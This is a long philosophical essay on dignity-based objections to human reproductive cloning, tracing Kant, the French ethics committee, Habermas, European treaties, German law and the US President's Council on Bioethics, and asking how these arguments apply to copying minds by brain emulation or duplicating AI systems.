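# Dignity objections to human cloning and the copying of minds for use

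## Cloning, copying a mind, and Kant's rule against using people

Reproductive cloning means making a child with the same nuclear genes as another person, living or dead. Nobody has done it, but the birth of a cloned sheep in 1996 started a long argument about whether anyone should. Opponents who appealed to dignity held that cloning a human being treats the resulting person as an instrument of other people's plans, or as a product made to order. European lawmakers adopted a version of that view, as did the US President's Council on Bioethics in a 2002 report.

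Mind copying means making a second working mind with the memories, character and abilities of an existing one. The copy could supply labour, carry out computation or keep somebody company. These are all ways of using someone, so anyone who accepts the dignity objection to cloning has some reason to think it applies to mind copying too, perhaps with more force. A critic will answer that dignity was always a vague word for two clearer concerns, the consent and the welfare of the people affected.

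### What a clone inherits

The usual method of cloning is nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell from the animal to be cloned. An electric current usually starts the egg dividing as if it had been fertilised, and the scientist then places the embryo in a womb. Dolly the sheep, whose birth the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced in February 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Most biologists had thought this impossible because specialised cells seemed unable to return to an unspecialised state. In *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues presented nuclear transfer as a way to find out whether specialisation permanently changes a cell's genes. The success rate was poor. According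 to Harry Griffin, the institute's assistant director, the team fused udder cells from a six-year-old ewe with 277 emptied eggs, implanted the 29 that seemed to be developing normally, and got one live lamb. Scientists have since cloned cows, cats, deer, horses and rabbits but, according to National Geographic, not a human being.

A clone has the nuclear DNA of its source but usually not the mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes in the structures that supply a cell with energy. Those structures come from the egg, so a clone grown from a stranger's egg matches its source slightly less closely than identical twins match each other. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) strictly defines "true clones" as matching in both kinds of DNA.

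A clone's genes do not fully determine how it turns out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* describes CC, the first cloned cat, whose source was a stocky, shy calico named Rainbow. CC grew up lanky, grey over white, and much more playful and affectionate. A human clone would presumably differ from the source at least as much, having grown up in another family and probably another decade. Most importantly, the clone would remember nothing of the source's life. People who paid to clone a dead pet often hoped to get the same animal back, and films have long shown human clones as adult duplicates. That hope and those films rest on genetic determinism, the mistaken belief that genes alone fix what someone is like.

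### What a copy inherits

That popular picture is wrong about clones but roughly right about mind copies. A mind copy starts out as an adult. It has the original's languages, habits and childhood memories, cares about the original's friends, and has plans for next week. The copy doesn't need an infancy to become somebody, because it already is somebody when it is made, and it may well wake up believing it is the original. From the moment of copying, the two lead separate lives and begin to diverge.

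Cloning a person and copying a mind differ greatly in practice. Suppose a company employs an excellent translator and wants another just as good. A clone would start as a baby, who would need twenty years or more to learn the trade and might prefer another, whereas a copy of the translator's mind would be a trained worker on the first day. Cloning is therefore a nearly useless way to obtain labour, and critics who worried about clones being used as instruments mostly had to worry about the hopes that parents or society would place on a child. The obvious motive for copying a mind is that the copy can start work at once. Unlike a newborn, the copy can also understand what is happening and object to it.

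Such a copy might come about in two ways. One is brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may write very much like the diarist. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

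Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Researchers would need a map of its wiring, some way of knowing how each part behaves, and a computer able to run the result. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest complete wiring map of any brain in *A connectomics milestone*. It maps the brain of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling them as out of reach. The fly map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an account from the MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that worked on it.

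The largest mapped sample of human brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues report is one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain. AI has cut the cost of mapping from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a small fish.

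A wiring map is also not a working brain. In September 2026, videos circulated that appeared to show the fly's brain playing video games, and some viewers worried that people were tormenting a virtual insect. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies." The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of individual cells. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. One demonstration's creator conceded that the system had overlearned a single song and made little use of what the fly "saw".

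Matching the human brain's size isn't enough for emulation either. One research group has run a simulation with 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, but estimated the connections from scans whose smallest unit was a cube three millimetres wide. By the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulation is far from an emulation of any person.

The other route is to duplicate an AI system that is itself a mind. An AI system is software, so it is easy to copy, but it is uncertain whether there is any mind to copy. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, described digital minds in late 2025 as still "largely hypothetical" but estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s. Shiller counts systems by outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they have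 experiences. The uses Shiller expects are still relevant. Virtual friends and personal secretaries make up much of the middle estimate, and replacements for office workers account for many of the minds in the scenarios with very high numbers. Even counting individuals would be hard, since one model on one set of machines might maintain a hundred different friendships.

Digital duplicates are a different case, and people already make them. A digital duplicate is software that imitates a real person's speech or behaviour, whether or not the software has a mind. Examples include chatbots that talk in the style of a dead relative, the versions of themselves that some social media stars offer to their followers, and the model trained on a diary. Making or using a duplicate can wrong the person it imitates, who may never have agreed, and the people it fools. But if the software has no mind, nobody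 wrongs the software itself by using it as an instrument.

### Using people, and merely using them

The objection that cloning makes a person into an instrument draws on the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant set out several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. One version, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means."

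Kant's rule forbids using people "merely" as means. A ban on all use of other people would make life impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to get tips, and customers, who use waiters to get dinner. On one account in that entry, I use you if I deliberately do something to you or with you in pursuit of a goal, and I intend your presence or participation to help me achieve it. A passenger uses a bus driver in this sense. A runner who happens to enjoy a stranger's singing on the way past does not use the stranger, because benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them. Using someone in this neutral sense is not necessarily wrong.

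Kant's own example of merely using someone is the false promise. I ask you for a loan and promise to repay it, knowing that I never will. You hand over the money, but you "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving" toward you, since you don't know what it is. Philosophers disagree about what separates merely using someone from using them in an acceptable way, and several of their answers depend on some form of consent. Some cases are clear, though. A mugger merely uses the victim, while a diner who pays and says thank you does not merely use the waiter.

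Kant meant the prohibition on merely using people to be absolute. A surgeon may not cut up one unwilling patient for organs that would save five others, and by the same reasoning, merely using a copied mind could not be justified by the value of its work, however great. But obeying the prohibition is not enough to act well. In Kant's view, showing contempt for someone is wrong even without using them, because the rule also requires treating people as ends.

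Kant thought that people can also break the rule by treating *themselves* merely as means, for instance by lying, although commentators have had trouble explaining how this works. Someone who has copies made of herself and hires them out may feel that she is using only herself, but a Kantian could object even if she were right.

Kant also defined dignity, in a passage that Hanna and Kazim (2021) quote at length in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*. Everything, Kant wrote, has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price "can be replaced by something else as its *equivalent*", while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. He distinguished a market price, for what serves human needs and inclinations, from an "affective" price, for what merely pleases our taste. Shortly afterwards he put skill and diligence in work under the first heading,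 and wit and humour under the second. So the qualities for which someone would want a copied worker or companion are the ones Kant thought had a price. He reserved dignity for morality and for humanity so far as it is capable of morality. Whether a mind running on a computer could qualify is disputed, and Hanna and Kazim hold that no machine could have a conscious mind like ours.

Copying makes this contrast between price and dignity harder to apply. A clone is not really an equivalent of the original, as CC showed, but a fresh copy of a mind seems to be one by design. If a copy fails, its owner can start another that is just as good at the job. That doesn't show that copies have only a price. A restaurant can replace a waiter at an hour's notice, and nobody concludes that the waiter was worth no more than the wages. But the new waiter is plainly a different person with a different past,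 whereas the new copy has the same past as the old one and would answer to the same name. This makes it harder to keep believing that something irreplaceable was lost.

### The translator

For example, a company might copy a translator's mind 1,000 times and delete each copy after 30 days of work.

The scan leaves the translator unharmed, and she goes home. No existing method would allow this, because researchers today map a brain's wiring by cutting a dead brain into slices. Each copy wakes with the translator's languages and her memory of sitting down for the scan, and with the same half-read novel and the same sister to telephone. The copies then translate different texts and have different thoughts about them, and by the thirtieth day no two are quite alike. Nothing they have learned or felt goes back to the original. Together they live through 30,000 days, or about 82 years, though each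 copy lives for only a month.

The example assumes that every copy is as much a person as the translator is. That is a large assumption, but without it the company might not be wronging anyone. The example leaves open whether the translator agreed to the copying, and whether the copies, once awake, agree to the work and to what follows it. The copies might find the month absorbing and pleasant, or they might spend it waiting for it to end. On the account of using given above, the company uses the copies, since it intends their participation and wants the translations. It also uses the original translator when it employs her in the ordinary way, and there is nothing wrong with that. The question is whether the company uses the copies merely as means.

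Opponents of cloning thought that making a person for other people's purposes, or to a pattern other people have chosen, offends that person's dignity, even if the person turns out healthy and glad to be alive. The company has made a thousand people for its own purpose, copied them from a translator whose work it liked, and set the date on which each will end. This may be a plainer case of the wrong that cloning's opponents described, a different wrong, or no wrong at all as long as everyone agreed and the month was a good one.

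## The European argument that cloning makes a person an instrument

Axel Kahn, a French geneticist who sat on the national ethics committee, brought Kant's rule against using people solely as a means into the cloning debate within weeks of the news about Dolly. In two 1997 pieces in *Nature*, Kahn argued that cloning embryos purely to supply cells for patients treats human life solely as a means. Kahn explicitly extended Kant's rule from persons to human life in general. Kahn also objected to cloning children. An ordinary child's mix of genes is left to chance, and Kahn thought this was the child's main protection against other people, including parents, settling its biology in advance. When the philosopher John Harris objected that a blood transfusion also uses the donor as a means, Kahn replied that Kant forbids using someone *exclusively* as a means.

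Either complaint can apply without the other. A king who wants an heir has a purpose for his child but does not choose its genes. A couple who clone a child have chosen its genes, even if they only want a child to bring up. European committees and lawmakers mostly presented the two complaints together, under the word "dignity", which makes it harder to tell which one supports the ban.

### The French committee's case

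After Dolly, the French president asked the national ethics committee (CCNE) whether the law needed changing to prevent human cloning. The committee answered in Opinion 54, *Reply to the President of the French Republic*, dated 22 April 1997. Its ethical part begins by rejecting the popular belief that a clone would be the same person over again. The committee called this absurd because even identical twins differ in the detailed organisation of their brains and immune systems.

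The committee also argued that clones would know they were clones and that others saw them as copies. It thought this would lower them to the status of objects, and might open the way to "new kinds of slavery". It called the genetic lottery a powerful protection against decisions by parents or society. Without the lottery, it argued, a clone's body would express "a genome chosen by a third party". The committee thought family relations would suffer too, since a clone would be both the descendant and the twin of the same adult.

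The charge of instrumentalisation, the European term for turning a human being into a tool of others' purposes, comes under the committee's third ethical heading. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who sets out to clone a human being has an aim that existed before the clone did.
2. That aim is foreign to the clone, who will be a new person and had no part in forming it.
3. The people behind the project therefore value the cloning, and value the clone only for what it does for their aim.
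4. Planning someone's birth on those terms makes that person an instrument, even if the aim sounds respectable.

The claim that the aim is always foreign to the clone is the hard one to establish, and the committee argued for it case by case. It spent little time on the crudest cases, in which somebody commissions clones as a store of spare organs or as workers with the right physique for certain jobs. It called these ideas monstrous and said it was astonished that distinguished scientists had aired them. The translator's thousand copies, each made for thirty days of work, belong with these cases. The committee considered such uses too obviously wrong to need an argument, but making workers is the main reason anyone would want to copy minds.

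The committee gave more attention to parents who want to clone a dying child. These parents would say they want the clone for its own sake, and they might believe it. The committee answered that they really want the dying child back. The clone would be a different person who looked the same, so the parents would be using one child to satisfy their longing for another. The committee said much the same about people who want to clone a dying spouse or themselves.

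This is the most persuasive part of the opinion, because it explains how someone could use a person merely as a means while being very affectionate toward them. But it depends on the parents being confused. The charge would not apply to parents who had read the committee's own remarks about twins and understood that they would be getting a different child.

Infertility gave the committee the most difficulty. Suppose a man produces no sperm, and he and his partner want a child related to them both. They clone him using her egg, which contributes her mitochondrial genes. It isn't obvious what foreign purpose this child serves. The committee replied that the child's instrumental nature was "as patent as his complete genetic predetermination", and that a desire for children "at any cost" couldn't justify cloning. A defender of the committee could add that the couple have turned down adoption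 and donated sperm, which suggests that they want the child to carry on a bloodline. But many ordinary parents want that too. The committee's objection therefore relied on the fixing of the child's genes, and its claim about purposes added little, in the case a fertility clinic would be most likely to meet.

### Habermas and the decision nobody can take back

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a reason why it would be bad for a person to have their genes chosen by someone else, even if that choice served no further purpose. In a January 1998 newspaper article, he described human cloning as a new form of slavery. Anja Karnein's *Warum dürfen wir unsere Kinder nicht klonen* (Forschung Frankfurt, 2009) explains the comparison and how Habermas later developed it.

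Habermas compared cloning to slavery because a clone would have to live under a judgement that another person passed on it before its birth, written into a genetic code that nobody can revoke. The comparison can look overblown, since nobody owns the clone, gives it orders or keeps its wages. But in one respect the clone's position is worse than a slave's, because nobody can release it from its genes the way a master can free a slave.

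Habermas distinguished cloning from upbringing, which also shapes children without asking them, because upbringing happens through communication. A child whose parent pushes them towards the piano can object at the time and give it up later. The clone never had that kind of exchange with whoever chose its genes. Critics asked why genetic influence should matter more than social influence. Habermas partly conceded the point, accepting that drilling a child from infancy until other paths in life have closed for good would be comparable.

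Habermas expected cloning to harm clones in two ways. They might never be able to see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives, or take full responsibility for them. They also couldn't see themselves as their makers' equals, because cloner and clone can never swap roles. Karnein stresses that Habermas worried more about the cloner's narcissism, and about the clone's knowledge that others had deliberately interfered with its genes, than about the clone's likeness to an older person.

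When Habermas extended the argument to other genetic interventions in a 2001 book, he conceded that a modified person would have a problem only if they discovered the change and objected to it. Parents could avoid that by keeping quiet, but Habermas thought children had a right to know. He would let parents intervene only where they could be certain the child would later agree, which he took to mean preventing extreme suffering. Some critics couldn't imagine a child complaining about a better immune system or higher intelligence. Habermas replied that parents can't tell what will widen a child's options, and that even a mild physical disability might turn out to be an advantage.

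Kahn came to use similar terms. In 2003, ULaval Nouvelles reported his view that cloning lets one person decide another's sex, face and body, and so amounts to taking possession of that person's body. He therefore argued that cloning oneself could not count as an individual freedom.

Habermas's argument has the advantage of applying even when the parents are neither cruel nor confused. Its weakness is that the harm depends on how clones would think of themselves, which nobody knows. Everyone has genes they didn't choose and can't change. Some clones might resent that another person chose theirs, while others might mind it no more than being named after a grandfather.

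### From argument to treaty

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, asked governments to forbid human cloning in 1986, before it was possible. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, the Council's ministers turned to their bioethics committee in May 1997 and had a draft treaty by July. In September, the Assembly's *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) urged the ministers to adopt the treaty quickly. The Assembly held that cloning violates the dignity of human beings "both as individuals and as members of the human species".

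Kant's rule forbids using people merely as a means, and it isn't clear how anyone could use a species that way. But the European idea of dignity has sources other than Kant. *The biogenetical revolution of the Council of Europe*, a retrospective on the Council's biomedicine convention, also names personalism, a movement that starts from the value of the person.

The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) opened for signature in Paris on 12 January of that year. Its preamble condemns the deliberate creation of genetically identical people as a way of instrumentalising human beings, and so as an offence against human dignity. It also mentions medical, psychological and social difficulties for everyone involved. Article 1 prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, "whether living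 or dead". Genetically identical means having the same nuclear genes, so the mitochondrial genes in a donor's egg make no difference. The protocol leaves the definition of "human being" to national law.

Article 1 bans cloning whatever the motive, so it applies to parents who want a child to love as well as to a manufacturer of spare organs. The parent convention allows states to restrict some of its protections for reasons such as public safety or public health, but Article 2 of the Protocol allows no such restrictions on the cloning ban.

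The Protocol came into force on 1 March 2001. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* page, 24 states have ratified it, most recently Türkiye in November 2017. Another nine have signed without ratifying: Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, San Marino, Sweden and Ukraine. France signed on the first day, and its ethics committee supplied much of the argument. Germany and the United Kingdom haven't signed. Failure to join is weak evidence of a country's attitude to cloning, since France and the United Kingdom ban reproductive cloning under their own laws and Germany's legislators meant to.

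Other bodies condemned cloning with less explanation. UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome in November 1997. Article 11 rejects "practices which are contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning" (as quoted in *Human Dignity as a Criterion for Science Policy*). The article presents cloning as a settled example of an offence against dignity without giving a reason. The declaration is not legally binding, although the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later.

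Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2000), on the integrity of the person, prohibits eugenic practices and the reproductive cloning of human beings. The Charter has bound the EU's institutions since 2009, as well as member states when they apply EU law.

Almost all states at the United Nations agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research and could not agree on a binding treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Governments that oppose all cloning can read "inasmuch as" as "because", while those that fund cloning research can read it as "to the extent that".

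### Germany's object formula

German law has the most openly Kantian account of dignity. The first article of the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and courts had to decide what violates it. In the 1950s, the jurist Günter Dürig proposed a test now known as the object formula. An act violates dignity if it degrades a particular human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. *Back to Kant!*, a 2004 chapter on cloning and dignity, calls the formula an adaptation of Kant's rule and notes that the Federal Constitutional Court adopted it. The formula identifies violations without first defining dignity, which made sense to lawyers who had recently seen a German state murder people with mental illnesses.

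Germany had already legislated against cloning when Dolly was born. Section 6 of the Embryo Protection Act of 1990 sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for anyone who artificially brings about a human embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person. But the legislators were thinking of older techniques than the one that produced Dolly, which involves no fertilisation. They defined an embryo as a fertilised egg from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse, or as a cell taken from an embryo that could itself develop into an individual.

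*Klonen zu Fortpflanzungszwecken und Klonen zu biomedizinischen Forschungszwecken* (2004), by Germany's national ethics council, the Nationaler Ethikrat, describes the resulting dispute over whether German law bans cloning by nuclear transfer. Some lawyers held that a criminal statute can't be applied beyond its own definition of an embryo. Others, including the federal government in 1998, argued that the definition gives the fertilised egg as one example and covers any egg capable of development. The council concluded that the law clearly banned splitting an embryo into twins but did not clearly ban nuclear transfer, and it wanted legislators to close the gap.

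The council's members voted unanimously for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about nearly every argument for it. Some thought that a person who makes a genetic copy usually has a use in mind for it, such as replacing a dead relative or providing compatible tissue for a sick one. Their critics replied that "instrumentalisation" was so vague that it could become an empty formula. They said that people try to use each other all the time, and that dignity rules this out only when someone counts mainly as a tool for others' ends. They added that parents could love a cloned child for its own sake, and that some people conceive children naturally to get a successor for the family firm or to mend a failing relationship.

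The members also disagreed about predetermination. Some objected that cloning lets one person's will determine what another person is like, as well as whether that person exists. Choosing a partner also influences a child's genes, but leaves most of the result to chance. Other members thought this argument relied on genetic determinism, and saw no ethical value in chance itself.

### What the Protocol's drafters fell back on

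The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) is a short official commentary that accompanies the Protocol. It gives the drafters' reasons, though it isn't an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The important reasons are in the four sentences of paragraph 3.

The drafters argued that deliberate cloning threatens human identity because it would give up an "indispensable protection" against a third party predetermining someone's genetic constitution. They based their further ethical reasoning "first and foremost" on human dignity, which they said instrumentalisation endangers. Even if someone could one day describe a case of cloning that seemed to involve no instrumentalisation, they wrote, that would not be a sufficient ethical justification. They also argued that everyone has an interest in keeping the composition of their genes essentially random,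 because natural recombination is likely to leave people freer than a predetermined genetic make-up would.

A couple might clone a daughter from the mother because they have no other way to have a child of their own. They might know she will be a new person, want only to bring her up, and do it well. If the French committee was wrong about infertile couples, nobody has instrumentalised this girl. The Protocol still forbids making her. Whether an act of cloning falls under the ban therefore can't depend on instrumentalisation, even though it appears in the preamble. In this case, the hardest for the drafters, the interest in random genes is the only argument left for the ban.

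The paragraph can be read more charitably. The drafters wrote of a situation that "might seem" to exclude instrumentalisation, so perhaps they doubted that anyone could ever check. Legislators often enforce a principle with a blunt rule for that reason, as when they ban the sale of kidneys even by sellers who seem willing. Or perhaps the drafters meant only that answering one objection to cloning doesn't amount to a case in its favour. On either reading, the Kantian ground still supports the case against cloning. But neither reading explains why the drafters went straight back to the argument about random genes, which they hardly needed if they thought instrumentalisation was always present, even when it wasn't apparent.

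The interest in random genes is an odd basis for a ban. The mother in this example has the same nuclear genes as her daughter, and nobody thinks they make the mother unfree. A set of genes can't leave someone with fewer options merely because another person had it first. If the daughter loses any freedom, it must be because a person selected her genes. That is Habermas's argument, and it has the same uncertainty about how the clone would feel. Andorno (2001), in *Réflexions sur le clonage humain dans une perspective éthico-juridique*, puts the idea in more legal terms, as future individuals' interest in receiving genetic information that nobody has predetermined. This is clearer, but it doesn't explain why that interest should override a couple's wish for a child.

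### Applying the two grounds to a copied mind

The Protocol does not apply to a mind running on a computer, which has no nuclear genes to share with anyone, but some of the reasoning behind it might. The charge of instrumentalisation extends easily to such a mind, although the drafters could have justified the ban on cloning without it. Their other ground, the protection of random genes, does not extend to it.

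The charge of instrumentalisation does not depend on genes. The translation company decides what the copies are for before any of them wakes, makes them to serve that purpose, and deletes them at the end of the month. If it replaces a failed copy with another from the same scan, it treats the copies as replaceable quantities in almost exactly Dürig's sense. The French committee's discussion of clones bred for labour would apply to the company with very little rewording.

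The committee's argument about grief carries over less well. It accused bereaved parents of wanting one person and making another. A widow might have a copy made from a scan of her husband's brain, and the copy might remember their wedding and love her. Whether the copy is her husband is debatable, but she isn't making the mistake of parents who clone a dead child and expect to get the same child back. Her use of the copy may be wrong for some other reason, but the committee's objection that the new person doesn't share the wish that produced him looks much weaker when he wakes up sharing it. This version of the argument is therefore stronger against copying for labour than against copying for companionship.

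The objection to predetermination doesn't apply to copying a mind as it stands, because copying doesn't replace a genetic lottery with a choice. It would need a broader principle, that no third party should fix what another person is like. At first sight, copying breaks this principle far more thoroughly than cloning does. The company has selected its workers' memories and tastes along with their talents, and nobody can reassure a new copy, as one could a newborn clone, that upbringing will make her different from the original.

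Yet the copy has had an upbringing, or at least remembers one. Her character formed over years in which people talked to her and she answered back, the process that Habermas contrasted with genetic selection. The company selected a character that had already formed in this way. If the original translator can regard herself as the author of her life, there is no obvious reason why a faithful copy, who remembers how she became who she is, could not do the same for her life up to the moment of the scan. The objection would be stronger if the company edited the copies first, for example to make them care more about meeting deadlines.

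The comparison with slavery, however, fits a copy better than a clone. Whoever clones a child makes one irrevocable decision, and after that has no more power over the child than other parents have. The company keeps its power over a copy for as long as she runs, because it controls the machine. It can pause her, alter her or delete her earlier than planned, and she cannot leave.

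## The President's Council's argument that cloning turns children into products

Some opponents of cloning think that parents who cloned a child would stand above it simply because they had made it to a pattern they chose, even without the lasting control that the company has over its copies. The best-known statement of this manufacture objection is in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the first report of the President's Council on Bioethics. President George W. Bush had created the Council in November 2001 to advise him, and the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass chaired it.

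Two earlier national reports had called human cloning unethical for the time being, because it was unsafe. The Council went further and saw no ethical way to find out whether cloning was safe, because that would require experimenting on children who had no chance to refuse. But it also recognised that an objection to the risks is not really an objection to cloning itself, and that somebody might perfect the technique anyway. Most of chapter five is therefore about what would be wrong with cloning children even if it worked.

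### Begetting and making

The Council started from the claim that a child is "not made, but begotten". On its account, a man and a woman give themselves to each other and a child may result, but they are not making anything. They may want a child very much, but they do not choose which child they get, the way they might choose a car.

The Council then contrasted gifts, which we learn to accept as they come, with products, which we try to shape to suit ourselves. The things we make are also not our equals, since "their point and purpose are ours to determine." A begotten child comes into the world the same way its parents did, and the Council inferred from this that the child is their equal in dignity.

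Cloning would change this because the parents would settle the child's whole genotype, its complete set of genes, before the child existed. They could decide what kind of child to have, whereas until now parents have been able to decide whether to have one. The Council used "manufacture" to mean bringing a child into being according to a pattern people had already selected, so that the child was in some sense "made to order". Such a child would be subordinate to its makers rather than their equal.

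This argument made it easier for the Council than for the French ethics committee to object to cloning by infertile couples. A couple who clone the husband have decided that their son will be his genetic near-twin, whatever else they hoped for. The Council could object to that decision without showing that the child would serve some outside purpose.

The Council expected cloning to lead more people to treat children as manufactured goods. Parents and doctors might come to think it right to exercise "quality control" over children, and commerce might follow, as it already had with human eggs. The Council mentioned advertisements offering large sums to egg donors with high exam scores. It thought the harm would be serious even if cloning stayed rare, because a society that permitted any cloning would have accepted the idea of manufacturing children.

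### What the Council conceded

The Council admitted that selecting an existing genotype is not yet designing a new one. It also admitted that in vitro fertilisation (IVF) has some features of manufacture, that doctors already screen embryos for genetic disease, and that some parents choose a child's sex. It replied that nobody controls the result of IVF, since egg and sperm still combine unpredictably, and that the existing kinds of selection give parents far less control than cloning would. It did not object in principle to treating a genetic disease in the womb.

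The Council acknowledged only in a note that it was "well aware" many children begin in casual, loveless or brutal sex, including rape. A child conceived in rape is as much its parents' equal as any other child, so the equality can't come from the couple's love or self-giving, which take up much of the Council's description of begetting. The only remaining basis for it is that nobody chose the child's genes. That brings the argument close to the interest in random genes that the European drafters fell back on.

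Members of the President's Council on Bioethics did not all accept every argument in its report. In a personal statement printed with the report, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga rejected most of its moral reasoning and complained of "unsubstantiated psychological speculations". One or two members could imagine someday accepting cloning in a rare, defensible case. But the members agreed unanimously that cloning to produce children was morally unacceptable and that nobody should attempt it.

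### Injustice without harm

The President's Council on Bioethics refused to rest its case on harms that a clone would feel, arguing that people can suffer an injustice "whether they know it or not". Its staff had drawn the contrast more sharply in *The Ethics of "Reproductive" Cloning* (2002), a working paper that did not represent the Council's official views. The staff listed psychological risks, such as a clone's confusion about its identity, and admitted that nobody could confirm them without producing clones. They also thought a clone might suffer an injustice by having a maker who stood above it as a "superior artificer". They called this a matter of principle, so evidence that clones were content could not refute it.

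The Council's argument avoids the weakness in Habermas's, which depends on how clones would come to see themselves, but it makes the wrong harder to identify. If a cloned girl is her parents' equal, they have not put her beneath them, and the worst they can have done is think of her wrongly. If she is not their equal, she has less dignity because of how they made her, which is an alarming thing for a defender of dignity to say about a child. The Council came uncomfortably close to saying it when it wrote that the uncontrolled beginnings of procreation endow each new person with dignity.

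A better reading is that the parents claim an authority over the girl that they don't have. A man who inherits a slave and never gives her an order still wrongs her by keeping the deed of ownership, even if she never learns that it exists. Parents who choose a child's genes might wrong her in a similar way, by acting as though they were entitled to decide what she should be. This explains how they could wrong her without her feeling any harm. But it applies only if the parents claim that authority, and a couple who clone because they have no other way to have a child of their own might not.

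### How far the argument is Kantian

Some of the argument is recognisably Kantian. The Council argued that a child does not exist only to make its parents happy, and it feared that people would come to see having children as a means to particular ends. It also drew on the research ethics codes that followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and it read those codes as defending every human being's inviolability.

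But Kant's rule is about how we treat people and doesn't make anyone's equality depend on how they came into existence. Kant denied that a free being could be something its parents had made, so it is hard to see how he could have considered a cloned child a product.

The contrast between begetting and making has an older source in Christian theology. Christians profess in the Nicene Creed that Christ was "begotten, not made", meaning that he shares God's nature, whereas something God had made would not. Gilbert Meilaender, a theological ethicist who sat on the Council, applied a similar idea to human beings in *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis. He argued that we are equal because none of us is the "maker" of another and we have all received our lives as a gift from the Creator. He quoted the theologian Oliver O'Donovan's view that the belief in human equality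 can only be a theological assertion, but added that people without religious faith can also affirm human equality.

If Meilaender is right about why people are equal, making a person would be so serious because one human being would be trying to take a position that belongs to God. Someone who believes in equality on other grounds, such as people's ability to reason or suffer, has no such explanation, since a clone can reason and suffer as well as anybody. The Council addressed its argument to the whole country and did not state the theological premise, which leaves a gap between its description of begetting and its conclusion about dignity.

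The ethicist James Childress, a friendly reader, told the President's Council on Bioethics in December 2005 that its report had not thoroughly established the links between dignity and a ban on cloning. His complaint was milder than that of Ruth Macklin, who had called dignity a useless concept.

### Embryos made to be used

The parents in chapter five want a child, but in chapter six the President's Council on Bioethics considered human embryos that scientists would create solely to use. A scientist might clone an embryo from a patient with an inherited form of Parkinson's disease, let it grow for five or six days until it had one or two hundred cells, and then destroy it by taking it apart for its stem cells. These could supply nerve cells for studying the disease or, if further research succeeded, tissue that the patient's body would not reject.

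The Council could not agree about this, so its members wrote opposing cases. Most of those in favour gave the embryo an intermediate status, above ordinary human cells but below a person, and would have allowed important research on it during its first fourteen days. They thought the reason for creating an embryo did not affect whether research on it was justified. If an embryo has no moral standing, nobody wrongs it by creating it for research. If it is the equal of a child, experimenting on it is abhorrent however it came to exist. If its standing is in between, some worthy uses may be justified, whatever the reason for its creation. They noted that fertility clinics also deliberately create more embryos than they are likely to use. A few members went further and saw no special moral problem, because they valued an early embryo no more than other human cells.

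The members who opposed creating embryos for research thought the purpose mattered a great deal. They argued that a couple having IVF create every embryo as a potential child, and so as an end in itself, even though some will die. A researcher who creates an embryo to take it apart, they said, never sees it that way, and turns human life into "nothing more than a resource or a tool". They granted that the distinction may not change what happens to the embryos, but they worried about what the practice would do to the people who carried it out and to the society that approved it.

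In the personal statements, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who supported the research, attacked this distinction. If it is wrong to create and sacrifice embryos to cure Parkinson's disease, he asked, why is it acceptable to create and discard them to treat infertility? The law professor Rebecca Dresser found it hard to see how anyone could show embryos special respect while creating them purely as research tools. Meilaender accused the supporters of letting some people's choices decide who counts. Scientists choose not to implant an embryo, he wrote, and then argue that it lacks the capacity to develop because nobody has implanted it.

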